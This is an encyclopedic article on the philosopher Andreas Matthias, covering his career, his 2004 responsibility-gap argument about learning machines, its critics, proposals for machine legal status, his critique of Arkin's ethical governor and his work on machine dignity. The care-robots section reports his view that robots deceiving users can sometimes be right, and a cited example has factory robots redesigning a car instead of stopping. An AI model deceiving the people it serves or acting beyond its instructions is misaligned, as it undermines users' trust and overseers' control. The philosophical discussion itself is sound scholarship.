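# Andreas Matthias: his career and his work on responsibility for learning machines

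## Career in computing and philosophy

Andreas Matthias is a philosopher and former programmer who has taught at Lingnan University in Hong Kong. He works on the ethics of technology and is known mostly for asking who is responsible when a machine that has learned its own behaviour causes harm nobody foresaw. In a 2004 paper he argued that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible, because nobody had enough control over the machine, and he called such cases the responsibility gap. The Irish Times article *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) credited him with identifying the question about twenty years before ChatGPT and similar tools made it widely discussed. He also edits the online philosophy magazine Daily Philosophy.

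### Some terms from law and computing

A person is morally responsible for an act when it is fair to praise or blame them for it. Liability is the legal duty to answer or pay for harm. A drunk driver who hits a cyclist is both morally responsible and liable, but a person can be one without the other, most easily in civil law. Matthias explained the difference in *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012) for a German student magazine. He said that criminal law is about guilt, while civil law is about economic damage and how to compensate for it, ultimately with money. A court can therefore settle a civil claim without finding anyone morally guilty.

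Under strict liability, whoever the rule covers must pay for damage even if they were not at fault. In many countries, this applies to keepers of dangerous animals. The payer can also be a non-human legal person, meaning something the law treats as a holder of rights and duties, such as a company. Matthias pointed out in the same interview that when a firm causes damage, the firm itself pays as a legal entity, not its boss or employees.

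In ordinary software, programmers write the rules, and a fault usually comes from a line that somebody wrote. A neural network, by contrast, consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, compares each output with the right answer and adjusts the connection strengths slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network may sort images or steer a vehicle quite well, but nobody has written down the rule it follows. What it has learned is spread over thousands or billions of numbers, and its makers often cannot tell from these how it will respond to something new.

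In reinforcement learning, a program has no list of right answers. It tries an action, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards actions that score well. It has to try some actions that turn out badly to learn which ones work, so some errors are unavoidable. These errors do little harm in a laboratory, but a machine that keeps learning after its owner has put it to work makes them among people. Matthias uses the term "learning automaton" for a machine that acts without human supervision and changes its own rules of behaviour while in use.

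### Law, philosophy and a programming job

Most of what is public about his education comes from Daily Philosophy's *Andreas Matthias on Writing About Philosophy*, an undated interview that must be from about 2022, judging by the books he mentions. He grew up in Greece and went to Germany after school to study law. There he took a class on the philosophy of law and found that the actual laws did not interest him. He wanted to know how laws ought to be and how existing ones had come about. He gave up law for philosophy, and alongside it studied chemistry, German literature and one semester of physics, and completed a master's degree in biology. According to a biographical note in Reisener and Lehr's interview, he studied philosophy at Göttingen.

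His teachers were all analytic philosophers, who work by logic and the close analysis of concepts. He tried to read Husserl, Heidegger and Foucault, continental authors whom analytic philosophers mostly leave aside, but could not make much of them, which he calls perhaps the greatest regret of his philosophical education. He had more success with writers on technology and society such as Langdon Winner, Andrew Feenberg, Bruno Latour and Jacques Ellul. He also remained interested in how laws ought to be after his law studies ended, and the subtitle of his doctoral thesis translates as "a plea for a change in the law".

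Matthias learned BASIC at twelve, near the end of the 1970s, from an IBM mainframe manual he had found in a public library. He wrote programs on paper without ever having seen a computer. Years later he bought a ZX81, a small home computer that used a television as its screen, and typed in some of the old programs, which worked. By then, in the early 1980s, employers in the provincial German town where he was studying did not ask programmers for qualifications, since nobody had any. Philosophy brought in no money, so he paid for more than ten years of study by working as a programmer during the day, and wrote his thesis at night and on weekends.

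According to Daily Philosophy, Matthias worked as a programmer at a German university for twenty years. He was at the University of Kassel at least towards the end of that time, since *The responsibility gap*, the paper that made his name, gives the university's Computing Centre as his address. He took his doctorate at the Humboldt University in Berlin in 2007 with a thesis on machines as holders of rights, which the Berlin publisher Logos brought out in 2008 as *Automaten als Träger von Rechten*.

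According to the 2012 biographical note, Matthias took his doctorate first and then worked for "over a decade" as a software developer at Kassel. The dates rule this out, since he was at Kassel by 2004, had his doctorate in 2007 and was teaching in Hong Kong by 2012. They fit his own account, in which he worked at Kassel while writing his thesis. The figure of twenty years is consistent with "over a decade" but harder to check, because no dated record shows when he started at Kassel.

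Matthias says he came to the subject naturally, because he was both a philosopher and a programmer and so looked for the philosophy in programming. In the early 1990s he was invited to speak to lawyers, who "all thought that I was nuts" and could not see why anybody would need laws for robots. By his account, nobody then took questions about the legal personhood of robots or responsibility for their actions seriously, but these questions are now part of mainstream philosophy.

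This is Matthias's own recollection after some thirty years, and he jokes in the same interview about his bad memory. The earliest of his main publications on the subject dates from 2004. If he has the decade right, he had been thinking about the problem for more than ten years before he published the argument, and had presented it to lawyers before he presented it to philosophers. That would help explain why so much of his early work is about what the law should do.

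### Lingnan University

The exact date of Matthias's move to Hong Kong is not on record. He was still publishing from Kassel in September 2004. The university's research catalogue marks *The responsibility gap* (2004) as "externally published", its label for work that a member of staff did elsewhere. *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, from December 2011, has no such mark, which suggests that he had joined by then. He was certainly in Hong Kong by 2012, when Reisener and Lehr spoke to him there over Skype and the note on him described him as teaching philosophy at Lingnan. He has said that he moved to Hong Kong twenty years after moving to Germany, but that figure is too round to narrow the date further.

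His title is also a little unclear. The Chinese text of the announcement for *Dark AI* (Matthias, 2020), a public lecture he gave in a university series in October 2020, describes him as assistant professor (teaching) in the philosophy department. Lingnan University's *Faculty*, an undated staff list that survives in a copy from 2024, lists him as Lecturer. He may have changed posts in between, or the university may have renamed the post.

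One of the courses he describes is on the philosophy of love, though he insists it offers no practical advice. He wants students to see that love, which they take to be natural and fixed, has varied a great deal between times and cultures. The course therefore follows ideas of love from Plato and Aristotle through Thomas Aquinas to the medieval mystics and the Romantics, and also looks at other cultures and at animal mating rituals. He has also spoken about machines outside the classroom. Lingnan University lists an interview on robot rights and responsibilities in January 2017 and a round-table discussion, "Rise of the Robots", the following month. The 2020 lecture was about the use of AI for crime.

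It is unclear whether he is still at Lingnan. The Irish Times placed him there in September 2023, and the latest record of him in the department is the staff list in the 2024 copy. No dated document records a departure. Daily Philosophy's *About*, in a copy from 2026, still calls him "assistant professor of philosophy", but it names no university, and he could have written the line years before. Lingnan's own profile of him gives no current post. The evidence supports only that he was teaching there by 2011 or 2012 and continued until at least 2023 or 2024.

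### The Dagstuhl seminar on ethics and trust

In April 2019 Matthias took part in a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science that hosts small residential meetings. *Ethics and Trust* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2019) records the proceedings. The 35 participants, from AI, robotics, logic, philosophy, linguistics and political science, met to discuss how to build autonomous machines that behave ethically and that people have reason to trust. Because the disciplines knew so little about each other, the organisers opened with seven twenty-minute tutorials, one of which Matthias gave. His tutorial is listed as "Verification, trust and human dignity" in the programme (Dagstuhl, 2019) and as "Two Kinds of Trust in Robots" in the proceedings.

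Matthias distinguished trust in a process from trust in values. A certifying body can provide the first by checking that a manufacturer has built and tested a robot properly. Trust in values requires the robot's values to match those of the particular person who uses it, because only then can it treat that person as what Kant called an end, someone whose own purposes count and who is never merely a means to another's. Certification cannot provide this kind of trust, because a certificate is the same for every buyer while people's values differ. Matthias doubted that the technology sector could provide it either, given how its business works, but his four-sentence abstract does not argue for that doubt.

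The psychologist Bertram Malle divided trust differently on the same day. In his scheme, people judge whether an agent is capable and reliable, and whether it is sincere and ethical. He had evidence from studies of how ordinary people understand trust. Matthias's distinction is conceptual and not based on data, but it covers a case that Malle's could miss, in which a robot is honest and decent by general standards but does not share the values of the person it looks after.

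He spent the rest of the meeting in a group of eleven that discussed whether an AI system can be a genuine moral decision maker. Some participants thought the answer was clearly yes and others thought it was clearly no, and the group tried to find out why. Their minimum condition for any agent, moral or not, was that it makes sense to explain its behaviour by intentions. A dog that follows someone with a sausage in their pocket meets this condition, but a falling raindrop does not. Beyond that minimum, they ranked agents by reasoning capacity, autonomy and consciousness. They rated a chimpanzee low on reasoning and high on autonomy and consciousness. They rated a self-driving car "intermediate", with a question mark, for reasoning, "quite high" for autonomy and "none" for consciousness.

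Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much of each a moral agent needs. Several members held that a being must have conscious experience before others can wrong it, but that it could act morally without any. The group also discussed John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a manual. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols does not amount to understanding. Many in the group found the argument weaker when applied to moral judgment, since a moral agent may not need understanding in Searle's full sense.

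The group could not agree on one definition of autonomy, so it used several. One definition calls a system autonomous if the only way, or the best way, to predict what it will do is to run it. This resembles the feature of learning machines that had troubled Matthias in 2004. Such systems are also harder for engineers to prove safe, because verification starts from a specification of what the machine is supposed to do, and the group noted that some kinds of autonomy make that specification hard to write. Fisher and colleagues give the views of the group as a whole, so none of these positions can count as Matthias's own.

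### Main publications

Matthias has published little academic work on machines. The philosopher John Danaher, who has also written about responsibility for learning machines, called Matthias's 2004 paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal", The Irish Times reported.

- 2004: *The responsibility gap*, in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*
- 2008: *Automaten als Träger von Rechten*, the doctoral thesis of 2007 as a book of 272 pages
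- 2009: *From coder to creator* (2009), a chapter in a collection by Rocci Luppicini and Rebecca Adell
- 2011: *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), in *Law, Innovation and Technology*
- 2020: *Dignity and Dissent in Humans and Non-humans*, in *Science and Engineering Ethics*
- 2021: *Live Happier with Aristotle*, the first of the Daily Philosophy Guides to Happiness
- 2022: *The Happier Society* and *The Simpler Life*, the second and third guides

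## The responsibility gap argument and its critics

Matthias based his 2004 argument on the control condition, an old rule of moral philosophy that people are responsible only for what they had enough control over. He took his notion of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. People have control in this sense if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) points out that Western criminal law rests on the same rule. A driver whose wheel comes off is blameless if she drove carefully, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. Matthias leaves aside whether anybody has free will, since societies have to assign responsibility either way.

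### The argument in steps

Matthias did not number his premises, but his argument comes to this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so the manufacturer cannot predict its behaviour and no manual can describe it.
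4. Often nobody can supervise such a machine while it runs.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. Therefore machines will do more and more things for which it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible.

The manual in the second premise can be common knowledge about how a product behaves. Everybody knows roughly how a candle behaves, so someone who burns the house down with one normally has only themselves to blame. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

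The fourth premise is meant to block the obvious reply that a person could be put in charge. A car's navigation computer has information the driver lacks, and a nuclear power plant's control system handles too many variables too quickly for anyone to follow. In a 2009 chapter, Matthias called this the machine's "epistemic advantage" and added senses that people lack, such as detectors for gamma radiation. In other cases supervision would defeat the purpose, since nobody would need the machines, he remarks, if each could have an expert beside it.

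The fifth premise has the least support. Matthias says that most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone, but he offers no evidence. Even if he is wrong, there is a responsibility gap whenever such a machine does harm, provided the first four premises hold. The fifth only rules out a ban as the way to avoid that gap.

Later authors often shorten Matthias's argument. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) uses two premises, that learning systems are hard or impossible to control and predict, and that a human being is responsible for an AI's actions if and only if they can sufficiently control and predict it. The "if and only if" is a stronger claim than Matthias's, since he treats control as necessary for responsibility but never as sufficient. The short version also omits the manual and the missing supervisor, and so leaves out his explanation of why ordinary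 machines don't create the same problem.

### How the programmer loses control

Matthias supports the third premise with a survey of programming techniques, in which the programmer gives up a little more each time.

| Technique | What the programmer can still do | What the programmer has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line code | Read, explain and correct every statement | Nothing |
| Symbolic systems, which reason from stored facts and rules | Read and correct the facts and rules | A clear view of the order in which the program uses them |
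| Neural networks | Choose the layout and test the trained network | Any readable record of what it has or has not learned |
| Reinforcement learning | Sometimes prove that performance will approach an optimum | A fixed system to test, and the option of removing every error |
| Genetic programming | Set up the simulated evolution | Authorship of the program |
| Mobile agents | Design the machine before release | Sight of it, and often the chance to step in when it fails |

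Genetic programming grew out of a simpler method. To get through a maze, for example, a computer generates many random strings of left and right turns, discards those that keep hitting walls, and recombines those that do better. After many generations, some strings lead to the exit. In genetic programming, programs evolve in the same way, so a machine writes the code.

The argument is stronger for some kinds of system than for others. Matthias says that symbolic systems pose no great problem, since people can still check and correct what is stored in them. A neural network that has stopped learning is opaque, but it stays the same, so the manufacturer can at least test it before selling it. A machine that uses reinforcement learning keeps changing, so its test results go out of date. Part of the programmer's control then passes to the machine's surroundings, including its users, and nobody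 can predict their influence in detail. Matthias describes the programmer's role as changing from "coder" to "creator of software organisms".

### The lift on the 34th floor

The paper's best example is a lift system that learns from the traffic in a tall office building and adjusts itself to keep waiting times short. If a week-long conference is held on the 34th floor, idle lifts should start waiting there and stop doing so when it ends. The system can learn this only by trial and error. Matthias imagines that it leaves an important executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses a meeting and somebody loses a lot of money.

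The operator, whoever runs the building, used the lift as intended and gave no command that stranded anyone, so by the control condition they are not to blame. The manufacturer can say that the lift changed its own settings after delivery, which made this particular wait impossible to predict or prevent. In another of his examples, Matthias has the programmer of a Mars vehicle reply that the learning method was appropriate and correctly written. The same reply works for the lift's programmer, because the code contains no error.

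The manufacturer might point out that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their optimal performance. Matthias answers that such a figure does not guarantee against errors and so does not help with the question of responsibility. He is right that the executive cannot work out whom to blame from a percentage. But the figure does show that the manufacturer knew bad waits would happen occasionally, and several critics think such knowledge matters a great deal.

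His other cases follow the same pattern. The Mars vehicle assesses new ground by comparing it with ground it has already crossed, and falls into a hole. A cancer detector for regions without a pathologist classifies doubtful cells as cancerous, which frightens some healthy patients. A robot dog, an imagined successor to Sony's AIBO, learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child.

### Blame and compensation

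Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together and separates them only where he has to. This leads him to say that the manufacturer can be neither morally responsible nor liable. The claim about liability does not follow, because a strict liability law could make the manufacturer or the building's owner cover the executive's loss without anyone asking who could have prevented it.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) distinguishes a moral duty to compensate a victim from both blame and legal liability. He doubts that it is always wrong to make blameless people pay for damage they have caused. Matthias knew that the law varies. He notes that nobody might be liable for the stranded executive under German law, but says one could still ask who is morally responsible.

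The best reply on Matthias's behalf comes from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They argue that deciding who pays does not settle who is responsible, since victims also want to know whether somebody did wrong. Liability law responds to provable harm, so a company that takes reckless risks without causing such harm will escape it, and a rich company may treat compensation as a cost of business. Strict liability therefore deals with the part of Matthias's argument that concerns compensation, but not with his claim about blame or the problem for criminal law.

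### Foreseeing a kind of harm

In a footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning lift if the manual lacks a proper warning about the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. Critics have given the concession much more weight, because it moves the question of responsibility from the moment of harm to the earlier decision to build, sell or use the machine.

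Königs imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, and who makes no effort to find or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders, and she is plainly to blame, however unpredictable it was. So responsibility gaps can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs asks those who believe in the gap to say exactly which cases are left. Matthias could accept all of this without giving up his argument, because the manufacturer in his lift example has done nothing careless.

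*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, challenges the argument more directly. It gives the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car at that moment, but the chapter holds him responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive. It applies the same reasoning to a passenger who chooses a self-driving car and a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. They cannot know which accident will happen, but they know, or ought to know, what kinds can. The chapter still allows for a responsibility gap where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

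This weakens the first premise as Matthias uses it, because he looks for control only over the particular thing the machine did. In his own example of a cancer detector, the designers expected false alarms and deliberately preferred them to missed cancers, so it is hard to say that the outcome was beyond their knowledge.

But foreseeing a kind of harm cannot be enough for blame either. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, point out that people who go on holiday know that planes crash and that muggers exist. If they plan with due care and something happens anyway, it is not their fault. The epileptic driver seems to be to blame because he took a risk he should not have taken. Someone who buys a well-tested car and follows the instructions is closer to the holidaymaker. If so, the responsibility gap includes only harms that come from reasonable risks taken carefully.

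Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would close even that gap. In their view, only those who can answer for their actions have a right to act freely, and machines cannot. A user therefore lends the machine their own right to act and must answer for how the machine uses it. This makes it clear who is responsible, but it holds careful users responsible for outcomes they could not control, which Matthias called unjust. It is also hard to reconcile with the holiday example.

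Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that knowing who started a machine does little to settle who is responsible for what it does. In his example, someone presses a button to start an automated factory that builds cars. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car instead of stopping. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button responsible for the whole result. He doesn't consider the redesign the robots' decision either, since they only ran a program that allowed for adaptation.

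### Gaps and ordinary accidents

If all that remains is harm that nobody was careless about, it is unclear how a responsibility gap differs from an accident. An example near the start of Matthias's paper makes the difference harder to explain. A technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle by remote control. A sandstorm blocks the view, signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents. He does not find this troubling, so he needs to explain why it would be troubling if a learning vehicle fell into the same hole. The only reason he gives is that such cases are becoming more common as society comes to depend on learning machines.

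The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller take the comparison further. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is to blame. They argue that people can accept the same of learning machines, provided that the machines reduce risk overall and for each person affected, and that engineers keep failures as rare as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers and courts know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but not for a machine whose behaviour depends on its manufacturer, programmers and users together. Leaving the standard to engineers would also let the profession judge itself, which courts have been moving away from in medical negligence cases.

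Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp also start from tolerable risk. As Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke summarise their view, what people call a responsibility gap is really a "control gap", which exists when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable. Below that level, the harm it does is an accident. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than colleagues is still responsible for a wrong they commit. The comparison is poor because a machine, unlike an employee, probably cannot do wrong. The control gap also gives engineers something they can act on, which Matthias's version does not, but it does not help much in deciding who should answer when a machine that ought never to have been in use hurts someone.

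Königs doubts that responsibility gaps matter, even if they exist. If gaps arise only where people took care, they do not protect careless people, which answers the common fear that people who cannot be blamed will stop taking care. The logic is sound, but it depends on people being able to tell what due care requires, which is often unclear with new kinds of machine.

Königs responds similarly to Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument that a war fought with autonomous weapons cannot be just unless somebody can be held responsible for the deaths. The usual rules require armies to spare civilians, keep harm proportionate and use the least harmful means. An army can obey or break these rules whether or not anyone is to blame. Königs suggests that a government could show respect for the dead in other ways, for example with monuments, although relatives would not learn from a monument whether somebody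 had done wrong.

### Denying the gap and dividing it

Tigard (2021) denies that the gap exists in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice with several parts, some of which people can extend to machines by imposing sanctions and correcting bad behaviour. Correction may well prevent the next accident, but it is a poor substitute for blame because, as *Find the Gap* (2024) points out, a machine has none of the moral and emotional experience that would make it vulnerable to blame. The paper adds that blame often fails to reach people in large organisations too, because few hold a role in which they must face those who were harmed.

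Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias found one problem out of at least four:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody is open to fair blame for a harm.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own decisions to each other, like a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a computer-aided diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation for what a public agency has decided.
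- An active responsibility gap exists when those who design or use a system do not see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or the will to fulfil it.

Matthias wrote about a gap in culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that even this gap predates learning machines, since bureaucracies and companies have long caused harm to which many people each contributed a little. Learning machines make the gap worse because they are hard to predict and explain.

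Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which means designing both the machine and the organisation around it so that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and trained people understand its limits. It is then fair to blame a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable car on the road. They draw on Fischer and Ravizza, as Matthias did, but reach a more hopeful conclusion because they look for control in the machine and the organisation together.

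In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp compares the definitions in use and concludes that the concept is defective. He proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Königs had already complained that Matthias's original description was unclear.

### A theorem, and the charge of fatalism

The most technical support for Matthias comes from *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), which models groups of people and AI systems that act together. It sets four requirements for any scheme that assigns responsibility to individuals: agents must answer only for what they helped to cause, they must answer for no more than they could foresee, at least one agent must bear a real share of responsibility for every type of outcome, and the shares must add up to the whole.

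They prove that no scheme can meet all four if people and machines influence each other in a loop and the machines' autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the smallest such loop. Autonomy here measures how far a machine acts outside human approval and on information its supervisors do not have. A threshold of this form follows from simple arithmetic. If each of *n* agents can answer for at most a share of 1 − *A*, where *A* is autonomy, together they can answer for at most *n*(1 − *A*), which is less than the whole when *A* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*. The threshold is one half for a loop of two and three quarters for a loop of four.

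How much this helps Matthias depends on the last two requirements. His example of the technician in the sandstorm violates both, because nobody is responsible for the lost vehicle. Anyone who accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault can drop these requirements and avoid the contradiction. The theorem is a stronger objection to the view that somebody must always be responsible.

Tibebu and Shemtaga, like Santoni de Sio and Mecacci before them, call Matthias a fatalist, meaning that he thinks the gap cannot be closed. Danaher reads him in much the same way in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), as arguing that society must either accept learning machines along with harms that nobody answers for, or reject them and lose their benefits. This reading has some basis, since Matthias presents the same choice in the abstract of his 2004 paper. But he also dismisses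 giving up the machines as unrealistic there, and says only that "traditional concepts of responsibility ascription" cannot bridge the gap.

Matthias ends the paper by calling for the gap to be addressed "in moral practice and legislation", which a fatalist would have no reason to do. He thought the existing rules had failed and wanted new ones, but he did not say in 2004 what they should be, which probably explains the fatalist label. His thesis three years later proposed giving machines legal rights, and the 2009 chapter set out five criteria for holding a machine responsible in a purely legal sense.

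## Legal rights, moral judgment and dignity for machines

### Machines that pay for their own damage

In his doctoral thesis, *Automaten als Träger von Rechten*, Matthias wanted the law to change so that machines could hold rights and answer for damage themselves. He explained the idea to Reisener and Lehr in 2012 by comparing unforeseeable harm from a self-driving car to an earthquake that brings down a properly constructed building. The state can treat such harm like the earthquake and hold nobody responsible, or it can look for someone responsible. If no human being can fairly be held responsible, perhaps the machine is the only candidate left.

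Matthias proposes a modest civil-law status for machines that act unsupervised and make their own decisions. He thinks a chess computer already does this within a game, since no programmer chooses its moves. Part of the value the machine produces would pay for insurance, and the insurer would compensate anyone the machine harmed. Matthias calls this status a fiction and adds that the law has many others, so nobody has to believe that the machine is a person.

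Matthias doesn't make consciousness a condition either. Nobody knows what it is, and people can only infer it in others from unreliable signs such as speech. Phones could already talk in 2012, and a conscious foreigner may not speak German. Legal rules have to be practical, so he would not base them on something so hard to establish. *Philosophical reflections on AI responsibility*, a German working paper that replies to his book, argues that responsibility requires more reason, freedom and autonomy than AI systems will have in the foreseeable future. This is a good argument against blaming a machine, but a car needs none of these qualities for its insurance to pay for damage it causes.

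Criminal law is harder to apply to machines because it deals with guilt. By 2012 Matthias had come to think that guilt requires capacities that no machine is likely to have soon. But he claimed that machines are easier to correct than people, since reprogramming a machine can guarantee that a particular fault never returns, while five years in prison may not improve an offender. Ordinary software allows that guarantee, but it is much harder to give for the opaque neural networks he described in 2004.

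In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, Teubner (2019) defends a similar proposal. Under German law, a firm that uses a person to carry out a contract is liable if that person breaches it. If the firm gives the same job to software and can show that it did nothing wrong itself, it is not liable, and the customer bears the loss. Teubner would give the software just enough legal standing for its wrong decision to count as a breach, for which the firm would pay. He thinks existing forms of strict liability are the wrong model because they cover dangerous things rather than bad decisions, and usually exclude purely financial losses. They would therefore not compensate the executive in Matthias's lift example, who lost only money.

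Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, responds to Teubner, but much of her argument also applies to Matthias. She points out that compensation is the exception in private law. Most damage happens by chance and the victim bears the loss, which lawyers do not consider scandalous. Treating harm by machines like earthquake damage, an option Matthias mentions but does not pursue, is therefore the normal approach. She also argues that the threat of liability cannot influence software, because programmers who can make it respond to such a threat can also make it avoid the wrongful act in the first place. This second argument works less well against Matthias, who wants the insurance in order to compensate victims and denies that programmers can foresee every harmful act.

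Her best point is that the law can assign liability without creating a new kind of legal person, as it already does with product liability. In Matthias's scheme, the premiums come out of value that would otherwise go to the machine's owner, so the owner pays in the end. Compulsory insurance for owners would have the same effect. The fiction mainly avoids calling a blameless owner liable.

The idea of making a thing pay is also very old. Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, describe a case from ancient Asia Minor in which landowners took a river to court for flooding their fields. The court fined the river, and the money came from the fares for crossing it. For modern robots, they see some sense in an "electronic person", a third category of legal subject beside human beings and companies, which the European Parliament asked for in 2017. But they also report that it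 is sometimes hard to say where the AI is located, and that a fund for victims may not protect them reliably against insolvency. Wendehorst (2020), a professor of civil law in Vienna, rejects the electronic person and thinks any real gaps have more to do with networked devices, where it is hard to find out what caused the damage. Giving machines legal status would not solve that problem, because the victim would still have to show which machine was at fault.

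### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that checks a military robot's use of lethal force against coded rules. *Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, describes this as the earliest practical proposal of its kind. Arkin borrowed the name from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the speed steady by letting in less steam when the engine runs too fast and more when it runs too slowly. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Matthias argued that the comparison with a steam engine is "dangerously misleading".

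Matthias's first objection to Arkin's design is that an army has a reason to build in a version of morality that favours its own side, because it wants to win and impartial moral rules would sometimes favour the enemy. The owner of a steam engine, by contrast, wants a steady speed and has no reason to tamper with the governor. Matthias concluded that the design makes effective control impossible. That seems too strong, since armies also have reasons to obey the laws of war and already punish some soldiers who break them. The army's conflict of interest is a better argument for outside checks. Matthias himself called for these in 2012, saying that independent third parties should design the moral software and that the public should be able to read the code.

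He also objected that morality is not a matter of correcting errors. A governor needs a target, such as a set speed, and reduces any deviation from it. An ethical governor would similarly steer the robot back towards a "reference ethical action". Matthias thought this leaves out conscience and dissent, because a feedback loop cannot decide that the target itself is wrong, as a person with a conscience can.

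Finally, he accused Arkin of confusing moral rules with laws, with the rules of just war and with rules of engagement, which are the instructions an army writes for a particular conflict. His example in the 2012 interview came from the rules for Kosovo that Arkin quotes in a book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, and another makes enemy aircraft legitimate targets when they fly over enemy territory. Matthias read the second rule as covering civilian airliners too, and concluded that the rules contradict each other. This example is weak, because a programmer could give the first rule priority. His better objection was that a secret circle of military officials draws up such rules, and that voters can neither influence these officials nor hold them to account.

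Matthias also distrusted Arkin's reports of early success because the US Army had funded the research. The funding is a reason to check the results, but does not show that they are wrong. Reisener and Lehr made a stronger case for Arkin's side. They cited reports by US Army mental health teams that human soldiers do not always act ethically, partly because of the stress of war, which a robot would not suffer. Matthias replied that every shop has some shoplifters, but nobody suggests that only machines should do the shopping. This does not answer their point, because if robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, that would be a serious reason to use them, whether or not they had a conscience.

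His other, better reply was that people can refuse immoral orders, as some Germans did under the Third Reich and some soldiers did during the Arab Spring, when they would not shoot at their fellow citizens. A working governor could also block such an order if its rules forbade it, but a government prepared to fire on its own people would be very unlikely to leave those rules in place.

Matthias also did not think that having a person approve each shot would help. He described a robot that detects the flash of an enemy gun and fires back within a tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to consider whether it should. He preferred an international ban on building and using such weapons, modelled on the agreements against landmines and monitored by the United Nations.

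When interviewers asked Matthias to imagine independent developers, agreed moral rules and public code, he conceded that a machine might act better in war than a human being, but said this would take "an alternative universe". So his case in the interview depends mostly on how armies and governments behave, but the argument about conscience would apply even if the developers were independent and honest.

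### Care robots and extended minds

In *Robot lies in health care*, Matthias (2015) considers users who know little about robotics and overestimate what a machine can do, such as an old person who talks to a care robot or a child with a robot toy. One might accuse the manufacturer of deceiving them. Matthias derives four criteria for permissible deception from an analysis of autonomy and trust, including how deception erodes trust in communication. He thinks deceiving the user is sometimes even the right thing to do.

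Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, agree that such robots can deceive, and argue that this can happen even if nobody intends it. Some people with dementia believe that an ordinary baby doll is a real child and give up their bed for it, although its makers only meant to produce a toy. In their view, deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. A robot companion may comfort an old woman but still harm her if her family decides that she has enough company and visits less often. A test limited to the interaction between the robot and its user would miss this harm.

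The other project starts from the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. They argued that things outside the head, such as a notebook that someone relies on instead of memory, can be part of that person's mind. Matthias (2016) separates a data claim, a causal claim and a computational claim that he thinks Clark and Chalmers conflated, in *The extended mind and the computational basis of responsibility ascription*. He gives up the parts that critics have refuted and defends the rest.

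He then asks how to assign responsibility to a joint agent whose computing happens partly inside a person and partly outside, such as someone who leaves some of their thinking to a device or works with a partly autonomous robot. Teubner suggests something similar in law, where people and software could form an association that acts and owes damages as one. This avoids having to separate their contributions, which nobody can do, but it only determines who pays the damages.

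### Dignity and the ability to refuse

In *Dignity and Dissent in Humans and Non-humans*, Matthias asks whether a machine could have dignity in Kant's sense. For Kant, a thing has dignity, rather than a price, if nothing else can replace it. Dignity depends on moral autonomy, the ability to give oneself moral rules through reason and to act on them. As in 2004, Matthias leaves free will aside. Whatever human autonomy amounts to, if it is enough for dignity, then a machine with the same kind of autonomy should qualify too.

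A robot may follow every moral rule without having any choice, either because it is remote-controlled or because its built-in program prescribes one moral choice and rules out the others. From the outside, nobody can tell this kind of obedience from a free decision to do the right thing. Matthias therefore looks for dissent, which he defines as the demonstrated ability to refuse a prescribed action on the basis of one's own reasoning and values.

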